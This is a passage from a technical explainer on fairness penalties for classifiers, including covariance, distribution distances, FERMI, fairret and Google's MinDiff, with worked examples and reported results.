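where n is the size of the group and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The penalty grows with the differences between these rates. A score of 0.6 counts as 0.84 of an approval when t = 0.5 and h = 0.1. For the Spread pair, the estimated rates are 0.84 and 0.62, a gap of 0.22 where the true gap is 0.33. Halving h raises the estimate to 0.32, but leaves less gradient for people far from the threshold, as with a steeper sigmoid. Because the estimate concerns one threshold, it is close to zero for the All approved pair. That disparity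 would matter if the bank later raised its threshold to 0.65.

Olfat and Aswani wanted parity at every threshold and considered equal average scores a weak guarantee of it, so they also limited the difference between the groups' score variances, w·(Σ_A − Σ_B)w, where Σ_A and Σ_B are the covariance matrices of the groups' features. This difference is generally not convex, so their algorithm splits it into two convex parts and solves a series of easier problems. The extra limit would rule out the Spread pair but not the Skewed one.

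*Making Fair Classification via Correlation Alignment* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) penalises only second-order differences. The method subtracts each group's average prediction, computes the covariance matrix of the predicted class probabilities in each group, and penalises the squared distance between the two matrices. In binary classification the two class probabilities sum to 1, so the penalty reduces to four times the squared difference in variances. It is therefore zero for the Shifted pair, which has the widest approval gap in the table.

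The team nevertheless reports smaller gaps on four datasets under all three criteria (demographic parity, equality of opportunity and equalised odds). One possible reason is that a confident classifier's scores lie near 0 or 1, so their variance is roughly m(1 − m), where m is the average score. If two groups have equal variances, their average scores must then be roughly equal or add up to roughly 1, and the second case is unlikely when positive predictions are rare in both groups.

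### Whole distributions

Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, describe a family of distances that compare entire score distributions. Each distance comes with a set of test functions. One averages a test function over the scores in each group, takes the absolute difference, and finds the function in the set that makes this difference largest. The choice of set determines the distance:

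- Step functions give the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest approval gap at any threshold.
- Functions with a slope of at most 1 give the Wasserstein distance.
- Smooth functions built from a kernel give the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance MinDiff uses.

Rychener and colleagues interpret the test functions as possible preferences. If the score determines someone's salary, a test function represents how much that person values each salary. A distance of at most ε then means that the two groups' expected satisfaction differs by at most ε for every preference in the set.

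For scores between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance has a simple formula:

W = ∫ |F_A(t) − F_B(t)| dt

F_A(t) is the share of group A with scores up to t, so the integral is the approval gap averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If the groups are the same size, one can compute it by sorting each group's scores, pairing people of equal rank and averaging the differences. For the Skewed pair this gives (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1)/3 = 0.13. The gradient moves each person's score towards that of their counterpart in the other group, so scores within one group can move in opposite directions, which does not happen with most penalties on averages.

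Squaring the difference inside the integral gives the squared L2 distance, which is half of what statisticians call the energy distance. It also equals an average over pairs of people:

L2² = E|a − b| − ½E|a − a′| − ½E|b − b′|

Here a and a′ are scores of random members of group A, and b and b′ are scores of random members of group B. The formula compares how far apart scores from different groups are with how far apart scores from the same group are.

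Rychener and colleagues tested this penalty against three others. They trained each method with 25 penalty weights, plotted accuracy against the Kolmogorov distance on test data, and measured the area under the curve, where higher is better. The "Sinkhorn" column refers to a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance.

| Dataset | Covariance | Density estimate | Sinkhorn | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
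| Drug | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| COMPAS | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Adult | 0.80 | 0.77 | (ran out of memory) | 0.84 |

The squared L2 penalty scores best on two of the four datasets and within 0.01 of the best on the other two. But the density estimate, which concerns a single threshold, scores within 0.03 of it on three datasets, even though the test measures gaps at every threshold. The covariance method's low scores are hard to interpret because it used a linear model while the other methods used neural networks. The squared L2 penalty has a clearer advantage in speed. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, training took about 10 seconds with it and 38 minutes with the Sinkhorn penalty.

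### Continuous attributes and general dependence

All the distances between distributions need groups to compare, and age has no natural groups. Covariance can be computed from age directly, but it measures only linear trends. If a model gives scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 to three people aged 25, 45 and 65, the covariance between score and age is zero, even though age completely determines the score.

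Oneto, Donini and Pontil's *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization* handles this by binning. The user divides the attribute into intervals, and the outcome too if it is continuous. Within each outcome interval, the method adds up the absolute differences in average prediction error between every pair of attribute intervals. Three age intervals would reveal the pattern above, but the user has to choose them, and the method ignores any disparity within an interval.

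The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) needs no bins. It uses one kernel, or similarity function, for scores and another for the sensitive attribute:

HSIC = (1/n²) × Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ × L̃ᵢⱼ

K̃ᵢⱼ is the similarity between the scores of persons i and j, centred so that every row and column of the similarity table averages zero. L̃ᵢⱼ is the centred similarity between their ages. The sum is large when people of similar age tend to get similar scores. With suitable kernels, the population value is zero only if score and attribute are independent. If both kernels are plain products, HSIC reduces to the squared covariance, so its ability to detect curved relationships comes entirely from the choice of kernels. Computing it requires comparing every pair of people.

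Rényi correlation, also known as maximal correlation, is the highest correlation one can obtain by transforming both variables:

ρ = max over functions f and g of corr(f(prediction), g(S))

In the age example, replacing age with its squared distance from 45 gives a correlation of 1 or −1, so ρ is 1. Mary and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a penalty for continuous attributes, using density estimates to compute an upper bound on ρ². Baharlouei and colleagues (2020) developed a version for discrete attributes.

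The FERMI method, which Lowy and colleagues present in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021), penalises a related quantity called exponential Rényi mutual information:

ERMI = Σ P(y, s)² / (P(y) × P(s)) − 1

The sum runs over all predicted classes y and groups s. For the four applicants used to illustrate the prejudice remover, whose group averages were 0.7 and 0.3, ERMI is 0.16. ERMI is always at least ρ², and the two are equal when there are only two classes. A model satisfies equalised odds if ERMI is zero within each label class, and equality of opportunity if it is zero within the positive class.

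These measures can in principle detect any dependence, but only between the variables they are applied to. FERMI treats the prediction as a class drawn at random with the model's predicted probability, so P(y, s) depends only on group averages. In binary classification, ERMI is therefore zero for the Spread and Skewed pairs, like the prejudice remover's penalty. A penalty on the dependence between S and the score itself would detect the dependence in both pairs.

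### Parity within a legitimate factor

Sometimes a difference in outcomes has an explanation that the designer considers legitimate, such as income in a lending decision. *Conditional demographic parity* requires equal approval rates among people with the same value of that factor. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, show how it can fail when ordinary parity holds:

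| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic parity gap is zero, yet at every income women's approval rate is 20 points lower. A designer could train a separate model for each income level, but each would have less data to learn from. Ghassemi and colleagues instead train one model with a penalty they call FairLeap:

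penalty = Σ over levels l of Q(l) × W(l)

W(l) is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores at level l, and Q(l) is the weight of that level. In the lending example every distance is 0.20, so the penalty is 0.20 whatever the weights.

The weights matter when the disparity varies between income levels. Suppose the 20-point difference exists only at high incomes and men make up 90% of applicants. If each level's weight is its share of all applicants, high incomes get a weight of 0.15 and the penalty is 0.03. If the weight is instead the average of the level's share among men and its share among women, it rises to 0.35 and the penalty to 0.07. The second option gives both groups equal influence on the weights, whatever their sizes.

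The team's other penalty, FairBiT, represents each person as a pair of income and score, and measures how much change is needed to turn one group's pairs into the other's. It weights changes in income heavily, which forces comparisons between people at the same income level. Models trained with either penalty need not use group membership as an input. Both penalties need several people from each group at every level, so the user must first divide a continuous factor such as income into bands. The user must also choose the factor. If past discrimination lowered women's incomes, treating income as legitimate carries that effect into the loan decisions.

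The measures compare as follows on the kinds of attribute and condition they accept:

| Measure | Continuous attribute | More than two groups | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Linear trends only | One covariance per group | Possible within label classes |
| Average scores by label | After binning | Yes, by comparing pairs | On the label |
| Density estimate of rates | No | Each group against the overall rate | On the label |
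| Wasserstein, squared L2 | After binning | By comparing pairs | On a legitimate factor, in FairLeap |
| HSIC | Yes | Yes | Within each level |
| Rényi correlation | Yes, with density estimates | Yes | Within each level |
| ERMI, as FERMI uses it | After binning | Yes | On the label |

### Why small batches inflate the penalty

Neural network training updates the model after each minibatch, a small random sample of the data. This works for prediction loss because the loss is an average over people, so its average across random minibatches equals the loss on the full data. Most fairness penalties lack this property because they apply a square, an absolute value or a logarithm after averaging.

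Suppose half the people in each of two groups have a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.8. The groups are identical, so the squared difference between their averages is zero. Now draw batches with two people from each group:

| Batch | Chance | Squared difference | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group has one 0.2 and one 0.8 | 1/4 | 0 | −0.18 |
| All four scores are the same | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
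| One group is mixed, the other is not | 1/2 | 0.09 | 0 |
| One group has only 0.2s, the other only 0.8s | 1/8 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Average | | 0.09 | 0 |

The penalty averages 0.09 across batches, although its true value is zero. Rychener and colleagues prove that, for any distance in their family, batch estimates are never too low on average. The excess also depends on the model. For the squared difference in averages, it is the sum, over the two groups, of the group's score variance divided by its number of people in the batch. Training can reduce that term by making everyone's scores more alike, which lowers accuracy without making the groups more equal.

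Larger batches are the simplest remedy. Buyl and colleagues found in a test on US census data that the average penalty across batches came close to its value on all 39,133 people once batches held about 1,024. They used batches of 4,096 in their experiments. The form of the penalty also matters. With 512 people from each group in the example above, the squared penalty averages about 0.0004, but an absolute difference still averages about 0.015.

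Rychener and colleagues correct the estimate instead. Their squared distances involve averages over pairs of people within each group, and the naive estimate also pairs each person with themselves. The last column of the table leaves out these self-pairs. It averages zero, although single batches can be negative. The correction works for the squared L2 distance and the squared maximum mean discrepancy. It requires at least two people from each group, so the algorithm keeps adding people to a batch until it has them. This makes the sample slightly unrepresentative, so the team reweights the prediction loss to compensate.

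FERMI's solution works with batches of any size. In the simple case of a squared difference d², the penalty equals the maximum of 2wd − w² over all numbers w. For a fixed w, this expression is linear in d. If the groups' sizes in the full data are known, d is a sum of contributions from each person, so even a single person gives an unbiased estimate. Training therefore alternates between adjusting the model to lower the loss and adjusting w towards the current difference. FERMI does the same with a matrix in place of w, which lets it handle several classes and groups.

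### Choosing the criterion and the penalty separately

Many of these methods tie one fairness criterion to one way of penalising its violation. Buyl and colleagues separate the two in fairret, a library for the machine-learning framework PyTorch. The user first picks a statistic that should be equal across groups. Equalising the positive rate gives demographic parity, and equalising the true positive rate gives equality of opportunity. Other options include precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and the ratio of false negatives to false positives.

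The user then picks a penalty. One kind starts from each group's violation:

vₖ = |γₖ/γ − 1|

γₖ is the statistic for group k and γ is its value for everyone. With average probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and an overall rate of 0.5, both violations are 0.4. The penalty can be the length of the list of violations or a smooth approximation of the largest one. In code, `NormLoss(TruePositiveRate())` combines the first option with equality of opportunity, and changing the criterion means changing only the part in the inner brackets.

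The other kind, a projection penalty, penalises the distance between the model's scores and the closest set of scores that satisfies the criterion. Finding that set requires a small optimisation at every training step, for which ten iterations were enough. In the team's example for demographic parity, a violation penalty moves all scores in a group by the same amount, while a projection penalty moves some more than others.

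The library also accepts continuous attributes, again for linear trends only, and several attributes at once. It treats each attribute separately, which can hide disparities between people with different combinations of attributes. Buyl and colleagues give an example with four people and two yes-or-no attributes. The people with both attributes or neither score 0.7, and those with exactly one score 0.3. For each attribute, the people with it and the people without it both average 0.5, so the penalty is zero.

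The code lets users choose the penalty and the fairness statistic independently, but how well a penalty works depends on the statistic. The experiments trained neural networks on four datasets with ten random seeds each. For demographic parity and equality of opportunity, both kinds of penalty reduced violations with little loss of predictive performance, and projection did better. For precision and the ratio of errors, where the model's predictions also appear in the denominator of the statistic, projection usually made both fairness and performance worse. The smooth maximum never increased the violation, but its gains were larger on the training data than on the test data, a sign of overfitting.

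## How does MinDiff work?

MinDiff is a fairness penalty from Google that brings two groups' score distributions closer together, usually among people who share a true label. The first version, from early 2019, compared only the groups' average scores. A second version, from later that year, compared whole distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Google's tutorials use the second version. Both versions suit products where few users have disclosed their race or sex, because the trained model can make predictions without that information.

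### The correlation penalty

*Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies a Google classifier that predicts whether an item breaks a product policy. The product acts against any item that scores above a threshold, so a false positive harms a user who followed the rules. Under the original linear model, the false positive rate for one group of users, "Group 1", was 5.3 times the rate for everybody else. For a second group the ratio was 2.18.

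The team added the absolute correlation between score and group membership to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × |corr(score, S)|, with the correlation computed over negative examples only

The published formula multiplies two separate sums where a correlation needs a sum of products, so copying it literally would not give a correlation. With two groups, the correct version equals

corr = √(p(1 − p)) × (difference between the groups' average scores) / (standard deviation of all the scores)

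where p is one group's share of the examples. Because of the division by the standard deviation, a model cannot lower this penalty by shrinking all its scores towards a common value, as it could with a plain difference in averages. But the penalty is still zero whenever the averages match.

Beutel and colleagues compared it with adversarial training, in which an extra part of the network tries to predict the group from the last hidden layer, while the rest of the network learns features that make this prediction fail. The false positive ratios for Group 1 were:

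| Model | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 2.62 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 1.44 |
| Neural network with adversarial training | 1.04 |
| Neural network with correlation penalty | 1.05 |

The table starts at 2.62 rather than 5.3, probably because these ratios compare items of similar difficulty. Several human raters had scored each item, and the team found that even among items within policy, those from a sensitive group more often came close to violating it. This accounts for part of the raw difference in false positives.

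Replacing the linear model with a neural network produced most of the improvement, and either fairness method then removed nearly all of the remaining difference. The team preferred the correlation penalty because adversarial training was unstable.

With one penalty term for each group, the ratio for Group 2 fell to 1.11. The team gives the starting ratio as 1.25 in one place and 1.37 in another. Group 2's own false positive rate did not fall, so the ratio must have improved because the model produced more false positives for everybody else.

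### Why the penalty uses only negative examples

False positives occur only among truly negative examples, so a penalty aimed at them leaves out the items that really break the policy.

Including those items would conflict with accuracy if one group breaks the policy more often. A perfect classifier would then give the groups different average scores, and a penalty over all items would push the model away from those correct scores and towards demographic parity. A perfect classifier gives every negative item a score of 0, so a penalty restricted to negative items does not conflict with perfect prediction.

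If false negatives do the harm, the penalty uses only positive examples. Equalised odds needs two penalties, one for each label.

### Why only some of the training data needs group labels

The prediction loss does not involve S, so only the examples in the penalty need a group label. In Beutel and colleagues' product, only a small number of users had shared their demographics. The team used this information for training and evaluation but never as an input to the model, so the finished model is attribute-blind.

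Scarce group labels create a problem for minibatches. If 1% of examples have a group label, a random batch of 512 contains about five labelled examples. Some of the five may not have the true label that the penalty uses, and the rest may all belong to one group. *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (Atwood, Tian and colleagues, 2022) explains that MinDiff solves this by drawing from separate streams of data. At each step, it takes an ordinary batch for the prediction loss and a fixed number of group-labelled examples for the penalty.

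This guarantees enough examples, but they may not be typical. If users who share their demographics behave differently from other users, equal error rates across groups among those who share may not carry over to the rest.

### From averages to distributions

In *Recycling Privileged Learning and Distribution Matching for Fairness*, published two years before MinDiff, Quadrianto and Sharmanska (2017) treated fairness as a two-sample problem, the task of deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. They used MMD to measure the distance between the two groups' outputs.

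MMD relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are. Quadrianto and Sharmanska showed that several earlier methods are special cases of MMD with a linear kernel, which simply multiplies the two scores. With that kernel, MMD depends only on the difference between the groups' average scores. Other kernels also capture differences in spread and shape.

They tested the method on 5,278 records from COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute and equal true positive rates as the goal. None of the models received race at prediction time except the one with group thresholds. The averages over five repeats were:

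| Method | True positive gap | False positive gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.257 | 0.160 | 0.637 |
| Support vector machine with MMD | 0.117 | 0.079 | 0.593 |
| Logistic regression | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.665 |
| Logistic regression with matched averages | 0.114 | 0.191 | 0.612 |
| Logistic regression with group thresholds | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.655 |

Matching distributions with MMD did no better than matching averages at reducing the true positive gap, which both methods were meant to close. Each roughly halved the gap and lowered accuracy by four or five percentage points. MMD also halved the false positive gap, while matching averages widened it, but with five repeats and a standard deviation of about 0.04 this is only suggestive. These results give little reason to expect MMD to help much in a linear model.

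### The MMD penalty

Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, put MMD in place of the correlation in Beutel and colleagues' objective. They named the general approach MinDiff, because it minimises the difference in some quantity between two slices of the data. The new objective is

total loss = prediction loss + λ × MMD(scores in group A, scores in group B), with MMD computed over negative examples only

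They estimate MMD from three averages over pairs of people:

MMD = average k(a, a′) − 2 × average k(a, b) + average k(b, b′)

Here a and a′ are scores from group A, b and b′ are scores from group B, and k is the kernel. The formula compares similarity within the groups with similarity between them. (Strictly speaking it gives the square of the MMD, but Prost and colleagues call it MMD.) They tried two kernels:

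- Gaussian: k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/l²)
- Laplace: k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|/l)

Both equal 1 for identical scores and fall towards 0 as the scores move apart. The *kernel length* l sets how quickly they fall.

Take two people from each group, all with negative labels. The scores are 0.2 and 0.4 in group A, and 0.3 and 0.3 in group B. With l = 0.1, the calculation is:

| Pairs | Differences in score | Average Gaussian similarity | Average Laplace similarity |
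|---|---|---|---|
| Within A | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.509 | 0.568 |
| Within B | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Between A and B | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| MMD | | 0.773 | 0.832 |

The Gaussian result is 0.509 − 2 × 0.368 + 1 = 0.773. Both groups have an average score of 0.3, so the correlation penalty is zero. Yet with a threshold of 0.35, the model wrongly flags one of the two people in group A and nobody in group B, which gives false positive rates of 0.5 and 0.

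Training can reduce MMD by making scores more similar between the groups or less similar within them. The gradient therefore pulls each score towards the other group's scores and pushes it away from the other scores in its own group. In the example, the pull is stronger than the push for both people in group A. Moving their scores to 0.21 and 0.39 lowers the Gaussian MMD from 0.773 to 0.630.

With either kernel, the population MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The false positive rates are then equal at every threshold, so an engineer can change the threshold later without making them unequal. Equality of opportunity is a weaker criterion because it requires equal rates only at the threshold in use.

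Small batches inflate this estimate, as they do the squared L2 distance, because the estimate includes each person's similarity to themselves. With 50 people from each group and an average similarity of 0.5 between different people, the estimate averages 0.02 even when the two distributions are the same. Quadrianto and Sharmanska used an estimate without this bias.

### Kernel length

The choice of l determines which differences the penalty responds to. The table below gives the Gaussian MMD for the example above and for a second pair of groups, in which everyone in A scores 0.4 and everyone in B scores 0.3:

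| Kernel length | Same average, different spread | Different averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.0045 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.020 |

When l is large compared with the differences between scores, the Gaussian MMD is close to 2d²/l², where d is the difference between the groups' averages. At l = 1, the first pair's penalty is about one seventieth of the second's, so MMD loses most of its advantage over the correlation penalty.

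When l is very small, any two different scores count as completely dissimilar. The penalty is high, but it barely changes as the scores move, so its gradient is too small to guide training. At l = 0.01, moving group A's scores to 0.21 and 0.39 leaves the penalty at 1.5.

Prost and colleagues varied the length l on the Adult dataset with λ set to 0.1, 1 and 5. Accuracy declined slightly as they reduced l from 10 to 0.1, and more sharply below 0.1. The gap in false positive rates was smallest at intermediate lengths. They found a good trade-off at around 0.1 to 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the model's scores. They suggested that the standard deviation would be a sensible choice on other datasets, but did not test this. The documentation for the version of MinDiff in TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning framework, nevertheless recommends the standard deviation as a first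 guess. The default length in that version is 0.1.

The two settings also interact. In the example, raising l from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the penalty by a factor of about 170, so a value of λ that worked well at 0.1 may have almost no effect at 0.5. An engineer who changes l needs to tune λ again.

### The Adult experiment

To compare the penalties, Prost and colleagues trained neural networks on the Adult dataset with sex as the sensitive attribute. Each network had one hidden layer of 64 units, and training used batches of 256. They averaged accuracy and the false positive gap over twenty runs for each value of λ.

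| Penalty | Accuracy | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 0.12 |
| Correlation, at high weights | falls to 65% | stays at 0.02 or above |
| MMD, at high weights | above 83% | below 0.01 |

(The team also gives 0.14 as the gap at the start of the correlation penalty's curve, without explaining the difference.)

At low weights, the two penalties performed about equally well. MMD did better only as the gap approached zero, where it lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave similar results.

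The correlation penalty's final accuracy is 65%, well below the 76% of a constant prediction. Prost and colleagues suggest that the penalty leaves some bias behind because it matches only the mean and variance of the two groups' scores. It does not match the variance, though, as the example with scores of 0.2 and 0.4 shows. This limited matching explains the remaining gap better than it explains the loss of accuracy.

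Dividing by the standard deviation may explain the loss. A model can lower the correlation by spreading out the scores of low-income people of both sexes, even if the average scores for men and women stay just as far apart. Some of those scores then cross the threshold and become false positives. MMD can instead fall when the scores of all low-income people cluster near zero, which also reduces the prediction loss.

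The experiment covers one dataset and one small network, so it does not establish how MinDiff behaves in over-parameterised models.

### Two production systems

Prost and colleagues also applied both penalties to two unnamed Google products. The first was a classifier in which a positive prediction is bad for the user, as in policy enforcement. They set the threshold to keep recall, the share of actual positives the model finds, fixed. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. Performance on the main task was unaffected.

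MMD cut the ratio by 46%, but people in the protected group were still almost three times as likely as the majority to be wrongly flagged. The team does not give the ratio without any penalty, so the total improvement is unknown.

The second product was a recommender system, which ranks items by the predicted probability of a click. The concern was that it might rank one subgroup's items too low. The team took pairs of items where the user had clicked exactly one and measured how often the model had ranked the clicked item higher. The gap is the difference in this accuracy between pairs where the clicked item belongs to the subgroup and pairs where it does not. They calculated the gap separately for different levels of user satisfaction after the click and added up the results.

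For ranking, the penalty compares two quantities within each pair:

- the clicked item's score minus the other item's score
- the clicked item's group membership minus the other item's, which is 1 if only the clicked item belongs to the subgroup, −1 if only the other does, and 0 otherwise

If the first quantity does not depend on the second, the model favours clicked items by the same margin whichever group they come from.

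The correlation penalty reduced the total gap by 60%. For MMD, the team reports a reduction of 65% "from the *Corr* number", which is ambiguous. If both percentages refer to the original gap, MMD was only slightly better. If MMD removed 65% of the gap that remained after the correlation penalty, the total reduction was 86%. In online experiments, overall performance did not change noticeably.

These results show that the method can work at the scale of a large product. But without absolute error rates or a description of the data, outsiders cannot check the results or judge how far they apply to other systems.

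### Using MinDiff in TensorFlow

Google released MinDiff in November 2020 as part of the TensorFlow Model Remediation library. A user wraps an existing model in a `MinDiffModel` with a chosen penalty and weight, then trains it as usual. The wrapper adds the penalty to the original loss. It has no effect at prediction time, and the user can save the original model without it. According to TensorFlow, wrapping a model discards any custom training procedure, so developers who use one have to write their own version of the wrapper.

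TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements* asks for three datasets. To reduce a gap in false positives, these are:

- the original training set
- negative examples from the sensitive group
- negative examples from outside it

The guide recommends MinDiff for models that perform well overall but make harmful errors more often for one group. Google's teams had seen it work well with 5,000 examples in each of the two extra sets, and using fewer raises the risk of worse predictions. According to the guide, the method is proven only for binary classifiers, and other uses are experimental. The guide also advises fixing an ill-defined task or badly skewed labels before trying MinDiff.

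The library offers three penalties: MMD, an adjusted version of MMD, and absolute correlation. MMD uses a Gaussian kernel unless the user chooses another. The correlation penalty can be zero even when the two groups' score distributions differ. For example, scores of 0.2 and 0.4 in one group and 0.3 and 0.3 in the other have zero correlation with group membership. The documentation wrongly states that this penalty is zero if and only if the two distributions are indistinguishable.

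*Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness* (Misherghi and Greenspan, 2020) demonstrates the library on a classifier for toxic comments. It uses Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that crowd workers have labelled for toxicity and for the groups mentioned. The original model wrongly flagged comments about some religious groups as toxic more often than others. The sensitive set contains non-toxic comments that mention Jews or Muslims, and the comparison set contains non-toxic comments that mention only Christians. There were 9,688 and 3,906 examples for the two minority groups. With MMD and a weight of 1.5, the false positive gap between the worst-affected group and the majority group fell from 0.024 to 0.006.

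The two gaps come from different thresholds, 0.45 for the original model and 0.40 for the new one. Misherghi and Greenspan chose 0.40 to keep the overall false positive rate about the same. Without this adjustment, the comparison could mislead, because a penalty that lowered every score would reduce false positives for all groups at the old threshold, and the gap would shrink even if the ratio between the groups stayed the same.

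The example is a demonstration, not a careful test. Misherghi and Greenspan examine one category and one metric, do not tune the settings, and report no figure for overall accuracy. According to the accompanying TensorFlow notebook, fixing the random seeds does not fully stabilise the results.

Google no longer develops the library. The last release, version 0.1.7.1, came out in May 2022, and the code last changed in March 2023. By September 2025 the repository was archived and read-only. Users can still install the package, which requires TensorFlow 2. The published output of the toxic-comment notebook was produced in July 2024 with TensorFlow 2.15.1, so anyone starting a new project with a later version should first check that the library works. The penalty takes only a few lines of code in any framework, but the separate data streams take more work to rebuild.

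### Several groups and several classifiers

A moderation system often combines many classifiers, such as one for insults and another for attacks on someone's identity, and hides a comment if any of them flags it. Atwood and colleagues studied how to apply MinDiff to such a system when several groups need protection.

The obvious approach adds one MMD penalty for every combination of classifier and group. With 100 classifiers and two groups, that makes 200 penalties, each with its own supply of negative examples. If each penalty needs 50 examples from the group and 50 from outside it, every training step processes 20,000 extra examples. The team proposed two ways to reduce this number.

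*Task-overconditioning* uses the same negative examples for every classifier's penalty, namely comments that break no rule. Normally the penalty for the insult classifier would use all comments that are not insults, including those that attack someone's identity. Sharing the negative examples reduces the extra data in the example above to 200 examples per step. It also matches the system's purpose better, because a comment that breaks any rule cannot be a false positive of the whole system.

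*Group-interleaving* picks one group at random for each training step and applies the penalty only to that group. This halves the extra data again, to 100 examples. On average, the penalty is then the mean of the group penalties instead of their sum, so keeping the same strength means multiplying λ by the number of groups.

Equality in each classifier does not guarantee equality in the whole system. Suppose that among harmless comments, the insult classifier wrongly flags 5% in both groups and the identity classifier wrongly flags 3% in both. If the two classifiers never flag the same comment, the system hides 8% of harmless comments in each group. But if the identity classifier flags only comments that the insult classifier also flags in group A, while the flags still never overlap in group B, the system hides 5% in group A and 8% in group B. Atwood and colleagues prove that task-overconditioning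 achieves equality for the whole system when classifiers never flag the same item. They acknowledge that this condition often fails in practice, since one comment can be both an insult and an attack on someone's identity.

The first test of the combined method, MinDiff-IO, used Civil Comments with three classifiers and four groups. Its trade-off curves were similar to those of the version with one penalty per combination. Both did better than a single classifier trained with MinDiff to predict whether a comment broke any of the three rules. For comments about Black people and about gay or lesbian people, where the initial gaps were large, raising the penalty weight λ narrowed the gap but reduced accuracy. For comments about women and transgender people, where the gaps were already small, a low λ gave the best results on both measures.

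The second test used a production system with between 10 and 1,000 rules and two groups with high false positive rates. The figures below are relative to the system without any penalty, and precision-recall area is a summary of how well the classifiers separate positives from negatives:

| Method | Training speed | Precision-recall area | False positive ratio, group 1 | False positive ratio, group 2 |
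|---|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty per combination | Too slow to run | | | |
| Task-overconditioning | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| MinDiff-IO | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

MinDiff-IO reduced the ratios by 35% and 17%, but it also lowered predictive performance by 4% and training speed by 14%. Group-interleaving recovered most of the speed lost with task-overconditioning alone and had little effect on fairness.

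The method needs enough examples that break no rule, and these may be hard to find when violations are common. Like the fairret library, it treats each group separately and can miss gaps that affect people who belong to several groups. Atwood and colleagues did not try to correct such gaps because very few of their examples had more than one group label.

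## Why can a model with a low penalty still make unequal decisions?

A fairness penalty depends on a model's scores, but whether an applicant gets a loan depends only on whether their score is above the threshold. Many sets of scores have the same penalty but produce different approval rates. For example, the prejudice remover can equalise the groups' average predicted probabilities and still leave a gap between their approval rates.

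Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, express the mismatch as a formula. Let t be the distance of a person's score above the threshold. Let step(t) be 1 if t is positive and 0 otherwise, and let φ(t) be the surrogate that replaces the step during training. Then

true gap − surrogate gap = average over A of [step(t) − φ(t)] − average over B of [step(t) − φ(t)]

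where both gaps keep their sign. Training reduces the surrogate gap, but no term in the loss limits the right-hand side. It is small only if φ stays close to the step or if the errors happen to cancel between the groups. For the linear surrogate, φ(t) = t, the error has no limit: at t = 41 it is −40. For the sigmoid it never exceeds 0.5 in size.

### The linear penalty does not depend on the intercept

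*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) tests several surrogates previously used in fairness constraints, which cap the surrogate gap at a tolerance τ.

The linear surrogate, which Zafar and colleagues and Donini and colleagues both use, compares the groups' average scores. Write each person's score as g(x) + b, where b is the intercept, a constant that the model adds to everyone's score. The difference in averages is

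(average of g over A + b) − (average of g over B + b) = average of g over A − average of g over B

The intercept b cancels in the difference between the groups' mean scores, and also in Zafar and colleagues' covariance, which is that difference times a constant. Changing b moves the decision boundary and therefore changes the approval rates, but it does not change the penalty.

Lohaus and colleagues show this with 600 artificial points in two groups. The classifier trained under the linear constraint has a surrogate gap of zero, but its positive rates for the two groups are 0.49 and 0.32. That gap of 0.17 is only slightly smaller than the 0.19 gap of a classifier trained without a constraint.

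Their recipe for the data makes it possible to calculate what other intercepts would do. If the two clusters in one group's positive class are equally large, any boundary of the form x₂ = x₁/2 + a gives both groups the same average score:

| a | Positive rate, group A | Positive rate, group B | Gap | Linear penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.77 |
| −1.3 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.87 |
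| 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.61 |

The penalty is the same in every row, so only the prediction loss determines where training places the boundary. That loss pushes the boundary close to the second row, where accuracy is highest and the gap is widest.

### Why flexible models make it worse

Changing very few scores can also shift a group's average. Suppose each group has 100 people, the threshold is 0, and every score is 1 or −1. The model approves 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, so the average scores are 0.2 and −0.2. If the score of one approved person in group B rises from 1 to 41, both averages are 0.2 and the linear penalty is zero, but no decision has changed and the gap in approval rates is still 0.20. If that person repays, the change does not increase the prediction loss.

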